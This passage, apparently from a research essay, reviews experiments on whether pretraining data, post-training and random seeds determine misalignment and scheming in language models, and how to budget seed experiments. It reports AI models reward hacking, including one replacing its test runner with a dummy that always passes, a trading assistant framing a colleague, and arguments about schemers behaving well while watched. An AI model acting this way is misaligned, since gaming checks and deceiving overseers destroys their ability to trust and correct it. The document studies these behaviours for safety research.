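| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
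|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same post-training, which combined imitation of example conversations with preference training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the aligned documents. But post-training did not preserve every difference. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

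Tice and colleagues ran each condition once, since one run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars reflect variation across eight prompt wordings, not across pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues' refusal rates give a rough idea of how much a second run might change the results. Their estimate from one model had a standard error of 3.4 points, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. If the rate of misaligned choices varies by a similar amount, chance cannot explain its drop from 45 to 9 percent, but could easily explain its rise from 45 to 51 percent. The rise also disappeared in situations the documents did not cover.

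The researchers call the behaviour of a base model prompted to act as an AI assistant its "alignment prior". This prior belongs to one particular base model and is the starting point for its post-training. The 45 percent is the share of questions on which one model chose badly, not the share of pretraining runs that produce a misaligned model. That second share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

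### Characters the base model can already play

Other work looks inside the network for the point at which such tendencies appear. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 through 17 checkpoints. At each one they had the model continue texts about a character with some trait, such as evil, and texts about a character with the opposite trait. They averaged the model's activations over each set of continuations and took the difference:

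v = (average activations for the evil character) − (average activations for the harmless one)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes its text more evil. The researchers could extract a working direction after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and the early directions still worked on the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean the same direction. Evil reached full strength early, while humour had barely appeared by the end. Most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) during post-training came at the preference stage.

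These results fit the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training selects one of them as the assistant. But a direction for evil may show only that the model knows what evil characters are like, which any network trained on novels and news has to learn. The researchers found much the same pattern in Apertus-8B, which was trained on a different data mix, so every pretraining run probably forms such directions, whatever its seed. Runs could still differ in which character post-training selects.

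*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how well earlier checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B predict the final model's pattern of sycophancy. In some cases, a checkpoint's answers when the user applied no pressure already explained 30 to 45 percent of the variance in that pattern. Adding the checkpoint's responses to pressure explained at most 14 more percentage points during pretraining, and this contribution grew only in post-training. So a model may have a direction for sycophancy almost from the start, while later training does much to determine when it gives way to the user.

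### Swapping the instructions

Finished assistants usually differ in both pretraining and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which stage caused their differences. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two stages by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each base on the set of example instructions associated with it and on the other model's set, using three seeds for each combination. Comparing models that differ only in base, only in instructions or only in fine-tuning seed shows the effect of that factor.

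The researchers scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers when the biasing element is added. The scores place each model in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together.

Models grouped by base more than by instructions. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, compared with 1.24 between models with the same instructions and 1.28 between models with different instructions. On two of the biases, the bases had moved in opposite directions in their original fine-tuning, and most models kept their base's direction after the swap. The seed changed the size of some biases considerably, but averaging over three seeds gave more stable results.

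The grouping was weak in absolute terms, since models with the same base lay almost as far apart as models with different ones. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size, pretraining text and developer, and the experiment included only one pretraining run of each. It shows that something about the base matters more than the choice between these two instruction sets, but not whether a second OLMo, pretrained on the same text with a new seed, would have had the same biases.

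### Values added late

Developers could avoid repeating all of pretraining if they could set a model's values just before post-training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on aligned documents that way. Their post-trained models chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time when the documents had run through all of pretraining, and 15.2 percent when the documents appeared only in a billion extra tokens at the end, which took about a tenth as much synthetic text.

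OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the late version on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned ones. A third copy received neither. They then trained all three with imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

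On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On tests that resembled ordinary chat, the models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untreated copy, and neither was consistently better. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that, outside the situations the documents described, additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did. Each condition had only one run, so some of the odd results, such as better behaviour after misaligned documents on one benchmark, could be due to differences between runs.

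Timing mattered more in Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a list of values the assistant should have, and had another model comment on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents from the point of view of an assistant with those values. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on them only in the final stage. Both then went through identical post-training.

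The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report or hide them. The model with early comments made the risky choice 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than ordinary pretraining. However, late comments were at least as good as early ones at helping the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

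The early comments improved results on the dilemmas only after suitable post-training. They no longer helped there when Minder and colleagues used the original answers to the example conversations instead of answers rewritten in the style of the constitution's assistant. Yet raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 percent had little effect on the dilemmas. Apparently, pretraining supplied the values and post-training determined whether the assistant used them. If so, the result can't be divided into fixed shares for each stage, because the effect of one depends on the other.

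This finding is compatible with Tice and colleagues' success with late documents if late text mostly changes behaviour in situations close to those it describes. Their documents described the situations in the test, and OpenAI's effect faded as the tests became less like its training text. Scale could also explain the difference, since in a smaller version of the persona experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the early model led on the dilemmas by about 4 points instead of 19.

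Post-training can still set a model's answers almost completely when it targets them directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions where the majorities of Democrats and Republicans disagree, changing only the share of training answers that came from each party. Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. On questions not covered in training, which the researchers tested in three base models, the answers moved in the same direction but less far.

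Whether retraining removed the preference depended on the method. A second round of imitation on balanced answers brought the copies back to roughly equal agreement with both parties, but preference training on balanced answers changed them little. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture of answers. A preference that forms at one stage can therefore persist through the next, even when the new data no longer favour it.

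### Cheating in most runs, misalignment in some

Reinforcement learning might also create new goals. Much of the concern is about reward hacking, earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring procedure. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before the tests run, so that the scorer records a pass. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack on the company's coding tasks also became broadly misaligned. Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples can produce the same kind of broad misalignment, known as emergent misalignment.

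At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the possible cheats, all four learned to use them under most training settings, even though the prompt also asked them not to. Broad misalignment was much less consistent. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. After reinforcement learning with different seeds, two copies of OLMo 3 7B framed the colleague 65 and 39 percent of the time. If each figure comes from a hundred answers, as the round percentages suggest, sampling error in the difference is about 7 points (one standard error), so the 26-point gap is mostly a real difference between the runs.

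In Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, also learned to cheat reliably, on a more varied set of tasks. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the models showed essentially no misalignment on unrelated tests. They were capable of it, since both became broadly misaligned after imitation training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general character, or that earlier experiments encouraged the link between cheating and broad misalignment by first training models on documents about reward hacking. They also acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds and settings.

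In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) linked cheating to misalignment in individual runs. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misalignment rose when a run began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. They also tried fine-tuning a copy of the model beforehand on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping it would then cheat without becoming misaligned. The documents instead increased misalignment. The four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

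Jose and Stastny counted each run as one observation, which was not possible in most of the experiments in this section. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one of these puts the four highest scores together. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest possible with nine runs. All nine runs began from one pretrained model, so the result is good evidence about reinforcement learning on that model but little evidence about other models.

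Training runs may be consistent in cheating but not in misalignment because cheating raises the reward. Once the model has found a cheat, training pushes every run towards cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led to cheating in all four models tested, and instructions not to cheat only delayed and reduced it. Framing a colleague in an unrelated test earns no reward during training, so training does not push the runs towards the same rate, and chance has more influence.

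### How luck can build on itself

The effects of chance can also accumulate during reinforcement learning in a way that they can't when the training examples are fixed. The model learns from its own answers, so an answer it happened to write early on affects which answers it writes and learns from later.

A standard example from probability theory shows how much early luck can matter when it changes the later odds. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the chance of getting between 40 and 60 is only 21 percent. If the urn always held one ball of each colour, early luck would average out and the chance would be 96 percent.

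McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on the same labelled sentences in different orders, so a model's behaviour didn't affect which examples it saw. In reinforcement learning, when two strategies earn the same reward, each gets reinforced about as often as the model happens to use it, so a chance preference for one can grow. The variation across fine-tuning seeds in the BERT experiments may therefore understate the variation among models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

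Using the same seed may give less control in reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues found that the losses of two post-training runs with the same base model and seed already differed at the third step, though both runs continued to see identical examples. In reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and the two runs then train on different text.

Chance also affects when a run discovers a rare strategy. If a model cheats on average once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 61 percent chance of never cheating in its first 5,000. Most runs would therefore have no cheating to reinforce by then, while the rest would have begun reinforcing it. *SimHack* (2026) reports that cheating starts earlier when a model makes more attempts at each problem, and that the start varies widely with the order of the problems. Chance matters less as attempts increase, and with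 enough of them nearly every run finds the cheat.

The feedback can also stop. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the update depends on how an answer's reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same problem. If all the sampled answers are the same, the model doesn't change. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) identifies this as a reason why its models kept making confident mistakes. Jose and Stastny's runs also stopped changing once nearly every answer was a cheat. A strategy that becomes dominant early, for whatever reason, may therefore persist because the model no longer tries anything else.

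Mendi and Bent compared two ways of rewarding an assistant for deciding when to speak. Performance differed no more between the two rewards than between runs with the same reward and different seeds. With only one run per reward, a researcher could have mistaken seed variation for an effect of the reward.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also amplify something closer to scheming, a tendency to behave differently under oversight, even when no training example demonstrates this and no prompt tells the model that it is in training. If training can amplify such a tendency only when it already occurs at some low rate, the outcome could depend on both the base model and chance in early sampling.

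### Changing the data and changing the seed

Most of these experiments changed the data at some stage. They show that the stage can influence a model's values, but not that random variation at that stage does. Tice and colleagues' documents shifted the rate of misaligned choices by 36 points, but pretraining runs on the ordinary text might all have ended up close to 45 percent, whatever their seeds.

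| Experiment | What differed between conditions | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Pretraining text about AI | None |
| Minder and colleagues | Comments in the pretraining text, and their timing | None |
| OpenAI | Documents added after pretraining | None |
| Itzhak and colleagues | Base model and instruction data | 3 fine-tuning seeds |
| Golechha and colleagues, with documents about cheating | Starting model | 2 reinforcement-learning seeds |
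| Jose and Stastny | Documents and prompts before or during reinforcement learning | 4 or 5 reinforcement-learning runs |

Differences caused by chance can also be mistaken for effects of the data. A researcher who varied only the data recipe of Chang and colleagues' models, with one run of each, would have seen large differences in which requests the models refused and attributed them to the text, although a new run on the same recipe produces most of them.

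The order of the training stages matters particularly for scheming. Once a model had become a schemer, it would behave well in training, so later stages would do little to change its goal. Chance would therefore affect the goal mainly at the stage where it formed. Tice and colleagues suggest that a base model that already leans towards the intended values might be less likely to acquire and protect a different goal early in post-training, but they did not test this.

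No published experiment appears to have measured long-term goals across pretraining seeds. *PolyPythias* compared accuracy, agreement and gender bias, and Chang and colleagues' work on refusals comes closest to measuring goals. One obstacle is that models small enough to pretrain many times are too weak to pursue a goal over a long task. Even Tice and colleagues' models, nearly seven times the size of Chang and colleagues' largest, could not handle tests that required tool use or planning over many steps. Ten pretraining runs on Tice and colleagues' ordinary text would take about 200,000 GPU-hours. They would show how much choices in invented dilemmas vary from run to run, but would not show whether any of the models had a goal of its own.

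## Which source of variation fits which question about frontier models?

The question of how likely training is to produce a schemer can refer to the next assistant a company builds on a base model it already has, the company's next base model, the models the whole industry ends up building, or the prediction of a theoretical argument about simplicity. These questions call for different sets of runs, and much of the dispute over seeds comes from answering one of them with evidence for another.

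| Question | Sample that fits it | What the sample holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next post-training of an existing base produce? | Fine-tuning seeds on that base | The base and the post-training method |
| What will a developer's next pretraining lead to? | Several pretraining runs, each post-trained | The data recipe, design and methods |
| What will developers in general produce? | Models with different data, designs and methods | Whatever the sampled developers have in common |
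| What does a simplicity argument about scheming predict? | Whole runs from random weights, or fine-tunings of a base, depending on where the argument starts | The training data and methods |

### The next model on an existing base

Fine-tuning seeds are the right sample as long as the base model stays in use, and developers reuse their base models. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of models that Ai2 built on OLMo 3 7B: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base.

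OpenAI seems to work in a similar way. Its first fully retrained base in more than a year came out in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Brockman calls that model "a beginning point" for a series. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on base models of the GPT-4o generation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (机器之心), but OpenAI has never confirmed this. If SemiAnalysis is right, a question in early 2025 about OpenAI's next model was mostly a question about new post-training of an old base.

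Successive models built on one base differ by design, as when Ai2 trained its three lines differently. A new fine-tuning seed changes only the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model happens to sample. Fine-tuning a base with several seeds therefore estimates what the current post-training method does to it, and the next method may have a different effect. Part of the result may still carry over, since Duan found that groups using different data and algorithms on one base tended to improve it on the same mathematics problems.

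The other argument for fine-tuning seeds is that a schemer has to know that it is in training, and it may learn this late. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple objective and gradient descent may easily give the model exactly that goal. An objective like maximising human approval is much harder to instil exactly, and a model that acts in the world benefits early from understanding its own situation.

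Some evidence suggests that this understanding grows in post-training. A commenter on *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned at length about what its scorers would reward, and whose awareness of its situation rose sharply during reinforcement learning. The examples came from tests whose prompts pointed towards scheming, so they are better evidence about awareness than about what the model does in ordinary training.

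The post treats the base model as the prior and argues that reinforcement learning adds little to it. A few megabytes of a reasoning model's transcripts are enough to teach its base model to reason the same way, whereas what the base model learned in pretraining takes up terabytes of weights. The reasoning model's thinking should therefore stay close to human writing, in which people trying very hard to solve a math problem are rarely plotting something. Because of this and related arguments, the post's author lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold from about 25 to 15 percent.

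The post accepts that a few megabytes would be plenty to specify a human-like schemer, but argues that nearly all of those megabytes go into better problem-solving tricks. Getting the model to try hard at all takes perhaps a few kilobytes, and current rewards don't push those kilobytes towards scheming, though that could change if developers design their rewards differently.

Even if scheming always began in the last weeks of reinforcement learning, fine-tuning seeds might not measure its overall probability, because the base model could still affect the chance that it forms. Scheming could appear late in most post-trainings of one base and in hardly any of another, if different characters are easier to bring out in each. The city models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* first saw their new task in fine-tuning, but how they generalised on it depended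 mostly on their pretraining run. Late formation would justify relying on fine-tuning seeds only if the between-base share (ρ) for scheming were low, and nobody has measured it.

### The next base

One reason to repeat pretraining is that a base model comes from a single run, and the many models that can descend from it all share that run's chance outcomes. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares seven released descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, including Meta's own assistant, a DeepSeek reasoning model and a model specialised in mathematics. Three of the seven are successive stages of one post-training run, so they are not separate attempts at post-training.

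Sharing a pretrained base doesn't change the expected number of schemers among a group of assistants, but it changes how much that number varies. Suppose that each of ten assistants has a 10 percent chance of scheming. If the chances are independent, the expected number of schemers is one, and there is a 65 percent chance of at least one. If all ten come from one base that fully determines whether they scheme, the expected number is still one, but there is a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of ten. Which case is worse depends partly on what happens after someone exposes a schemer. People could probably switch to one of the other nine if the outcomes were independent, but not if all ten shared a base, because the other nine would be schemers too.

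Test results carry over between siblings for the same reason. Chang and colleagues took the requests that a post-trained model failed to refuse in at least 90 percent of attempts. A second post-training of the same base also met that threshold on 75.0 percent of those requests, compared with 60.9 percent for a model from another pretraining seed and 58.7 percent for a model from another data recipe. They also ranked 91 ways of wording a harmful request by how rarely models refused them. The same wording ranked first for both models in 67 percent of pairs that shared a base and in 27 percent of pairs that shared only a recipe.

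A developer that keeps using the same base model can test it directly, so it doesn't need to know how other pretraining runs would have turned out. That changes when it pretrains a new base, because the good behaviour of the old models may be weak evidence about the recipe. Three well-behaved assistants fine-tuned from one base may amount to only one observation of the recipe. If the base determines the outcome, a recipe that produces misbehaving assistants nine times in ten would still have a 10 percent chance of giving three well-behaved ones.

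Base models at frontier scale may differ too little for the choice of pretraining seed to matter, since larger runs behave more alike on ordinary text. Fine-tuning one base model many times could not confirm this, because every run would start from the same base.

### What other developers will build

Even a hundred pretraining runs on one recipe would show only the variation that comes from chance within that recipe. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger list variance across seeds separately from sensitivity to small changes in the set-up, but they suspect the two go together. If so, variation across seeds would be a rough guide to differences between laboratories' models.

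One commenter on their post gave a small counterexample. A simple network trained on toy data settles on one boundary between two classes. If a penalty on large weights applies for the first hundred steps or so and then stops, the network settles on a different boundary and keeps it for at least 5,000 further steps. The commenter's point was that an outcome may be almost unreachable by chance and still be easy to reach by a nudge. Suppose that only one random start in 10^15 leads to it. Since

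log₂(10^15) ≈ 50,

picking it out takes about 50 bits of selection, more than any number of seeds could supply. A hundred steps with a penalty supply them easily.

The reply in the same discussion was mostly about terminology. The other commenter agreed that a deliberate push could send training elsewhere, but wouldn't call that path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that the procedure actually produces. Both commenters can be right, and the difference matters for forecasting. If every developer used one fixed procedure, forecasters could ignore the outcomes that seeds never reach. But developers change their procedures all the time, and nobody checks whether each change happens to be such a push.

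In larger models, training on Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs cut the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, and a new seed on the ordinary text would be unlikely to do the same. Some properties, though, vary little more between recipes than between seeds. When Chang and colleagues changed the recipe as well as the seed, refusal profiles became only slightly less alike. Their recipes shared one network design and one post-training, so this result can't be extended to differences between companies.

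For questions about developers in general, the natural sample is a set of models from different developers, but such samples are small. The six base models in *Represented but misread* come from four developers, and two of the five pairs of base and assistant models that *Same Targets, Different Computation* uses for breadth are versions of Qwen. Models from one company resemble each other much as fine-tunings of one base do, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of companies than to the number of models. Companies also copy each other's methods and train on overlapping text, so a mechanism found in all their models might reflect a general property of gradient descent or only common industry practice in 2026.

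A commenter on the path-dependence post doubted that one answer holds for all of machine learning, and thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not. That seems the sensible reading of the experiments so far. It also means a developer could try to choose a process whose outcome varies less.

### Runs that developers hold back

Experiments with seeds normally count every run, but the public sees only the models that a developer chose to release. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed the release of its strongest model, Astra, over safety problems, according to a Chinese news report from 机器之心. Another Chinese news report, *奥特曼：GPT-6早训练完了，更更更强的模型很快发布* (梦晨, 2026), adds that OpenAI had paused the training of a different, future model for safety reasons. Neither a delay nor a pause is a discarded run, but both show that which models come out depends on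 how they behave before release. Released models are therefore not random draws from p(m), the distribution of mechanisms that the whole procedure produces.

The effect of this selection depends on which kinds of misalignment the tests detect. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 20 misbehave openly, 5 are misaligned but behave well, and 75 are fine. If a developer discards the open cases and releases from the remaining 80, the misaligned share falls from 25 to 6.25 percent, but the share of hidden cases rises from 5 to 6.25 percent. Selection therefore does little to reduce scheming unless the tests detect it, and a clean record among released models is weaker evidence than the same record among all runs.

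What the developer does after a failed test also matters. It can post-train the same base again or pretrain a new one. In the invented case where one base in ten is unusual, fine-tuning a base that has already produced mechanism m will probably produce m again, while a new base probably won't. The developer can also try to train the bad behaviour away. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger expects this to go badly with a schemer, because the model would have to change less to become more careful about when it misbehaves than to give up its goal.

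A seed experiment can allow for all this by applying the developer's tests to every run and reporting the rate of m among all runs and among those that pass. The comparison would need a way to detect m that the developer's tests don't use.

### What a simplicity argument predicts

Hubinger's talk considers high and low path dependence separately. With high path dependence, the outcome depends on the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, the model has only rough substitutes for the intended goal, which he calls proxies. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to head for the right-hand side of the screen because the coin had always been there. If training perfected the proxies before the model understood that it was in training, the model would end up with the right goal and have no reason to scheme. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for a complicated goal,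 because improving a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, while learning about the world continues to help.

Hubinger thinks it more likely that the model's knowledge of what its developers want becomes more accurate than its proxies, so that closing the gap improves its performance. Gradient descent could replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want, but the pointer has to be exactly right and may need many corrections. It could instead turn the proxies into long-term goals. The model then works out that it should do well in training for now, and uses everything it knows about the developers' wishes to do so. Hubinger considers this the shorter path. Afterwards the content of the goal no longer affects performance, so training stops changing it.

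On this account, models from different runs could end up with different goals, depending on which proxies they had when they came to understand training. This variation would appear across fine-tuning seeds if the proxies came from reinforcement learning. If they came from pretraining, all models fine-tuned from the same base would tend to keep similar proxies.

If path dependence is low, every run ends at much the same solution, and Hubinger asks which solution is simplest to specify. A schemer needs only some simple long-term goal, while an aligned model has to contain the developers' goal or a reliable pointer to it. The schemer spends extra computation working out what to do, but Hubinger expects simplicity to outweigh speed. He concludes that training leads to schemers by default whether path dependence is high or low. Path dependence changes what repeated runs could reveal more than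 it changes his forecast. If it is low, one model whose goals somebody could read would nearly settle whether training produces schemers, and a developer with a bad result could not avoid it by trying another seed.

An argument from simplicity also has to specify the starting point from which simplicity is measured. If that point is random weights, the argument is about the whole training procedure, so testing it takes whole training runs, including pretraining. If the argument predicts scheming in nearly every run, a single verified counterexample from any base model would be enough to reject it. Testing a prediction of scheming in a quarter of runs takes many independent runs.

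If simplicity is measured from the base model, the simplest solution is the one that requires the smallest change to that model, which could reverse the ranking of solutions. A goal such as making paperclips forever is short to describe, but it may be far from any character the base model readily plays. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives roughly this reason for optimism. Fine-tuning seeds test this version of simplicity for one base model at a time, because the size of the change can differ between base models. In Hubinger's accounting with randomly written programs, each extra bit halves the probability of a class of goals. If making a goal long-term took 7 extra bits from one base model and 10 from another, the first would be up to eight times as likely to yield a schemer.

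A few dozen seeds can't measure how unlikely a rare outcome is. Hubinger describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning how strongly training favours schemers over aligned models. At 10 bits, about one run in a thousand would produce an aligned model, and perhaps a modest change to training would be enough to favour it. At 10,000 bits, an aligned model would never turn up. We can expect to see an outcome in 25 runs only if its probability is at least about 1 in 25, or 4.6 bits. If all 25 came out the same way, we couldn't tell whether the gap was 6 bits or 6,000.

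### Dividing a budget between bases and fine-tunings

Suppose the question does call for several bases. Pretraining one costs C, and each fine-tuning, including the tests on the result, costs c. With K bases and n fine-tunings of each, the total cost is K(C + nc), and the variance of the estimated average is

(σ²/K) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For a fixed budget, K shrinks in proportion as C + nc grows, so the best n is the one that makes (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)(C + nc) smallest. Multiplied out, only two terms depend on n. One is ρcn, the cost of fine-tuning a base again when the result will mostly repeat itself. The other is (1 − ρ)C/n, the cost of not getting full use out of an expensive base. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

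n = √( (C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If pretraining a base takes 100 times as much compute as a fine-tuning, the best n is about 3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 15 when ρ is 0.3. The table shows how many independent runs of the whole procedure each choice is equivalent to, on a budget of 20 pretraining runs.

| Fine-tunings per base | Bases the budget allows | Worth in independent runs, ρ = 0.9 | Worth in independent runs, ρ = 0.3 |
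|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 | 36 |
| 15 | 17 | 19 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 33 |

When ρ is high, the choice of n, the number of fine-tunings per base, hardly matters until n gets very large. When ρ is low, running only one fine-tuning per base wastes most of the money. Researchers usually don't know ρ, so they should lean towards the larger n. They need at least two fine-tunings per base anyway to estimate ρ.

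Pretraining cost about 25 times as much as post-training for Chang and colleagues' billion-weight models. At that ratio, the formula gives about four post-trainings per base for measuring the average refusal rate, where ρ was about 0.63, and one or two for measuring the pattern of refusals, where ρ was 0.92. Long reinforcement learning lowers the ratio. If post-training cost as much as pretraining, the best number of post-trainings per base would be one or two even at a ρ of 0.3, and there would be little to gain from reusing bases.

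The formula minimises the error of an average, but sometimes the aim is to find an unusual base model. If one base in ten is unusual, a 95 percent chance of including at least one takes 29 bases, however many times one fine-tunes each. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so 29 would take about 435,000 hours.

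### When nobody can repeat the pretraining

Most researchers will never pretrain a large model, but they can use other people's runs. Public sets include the 25 MultiBERTs, the ten Pythia seeds at each of five sizes, and DataDecide's three runs for each of 25 recipes. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post recommends a Stanford set with five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and 600 saved checkpoints.

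Since these bases are free to use, the formula no longer applies. The best plan is to use every available base and spend the whole budget on fine-tuning, until the number of bases limits precision. With DataDecide's three bases per recipe, one post-training run per base gives the average refusal rate with a standard error of 2.0 points, and unlimited runs on those bases would only lower that to about 1.6. The larger problem is that none of these models has much more than a billion weights, so they can supply a first guess at ρ for a larger experiment but can't replace that experiment.

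Another stand-in is to branch one run near its end and finish each branch with a different data order. This can take little extra compute, since each of Lu and colleagues' branches added about 1 percent to the tokens already used. They also found that branches can look alike after the first stage of post-training but differ after the next, so a test on branches has to include the full post-training.

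Branches of a run share everything that was fixed before they split. If they differ clearly after post-training, whole runs very probably differ too, and by at least as much. Agreement between branches is hard to interpret, because a property that each run fixes early, but differently, would look stable across late branches. Kwok and colleagues found that networks are most sensitive to small changes early in training. Hebbar and Hubinger similarly distinguish how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one from how well one run predicts another, and leave open how the two are related.

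Agreement between short branches is even less informative at larger scale. The protective effect of Lu and colleagues' safety text almost vanished when they split the run after trillions of tokens and kept the branches the same length. At frontier scale, short branches would probably agree on almost everything.

Splitting the run at several points would be more informative. One extra branch from each of 90, 70 and 50 percent of the way through would take 0.9 times the compute of a full pretraining run. If the post-trained models differed more the earlier their branches split, the trend would give a rough minimum for the difference between whole runs. The branches would share the first half of training, so they would not show differences that arise there. In Park's city models, the internal maps hardly changed after the first 15 percent of training. A branch early enough to affect such maps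 would take nearly as much compute as a second run.
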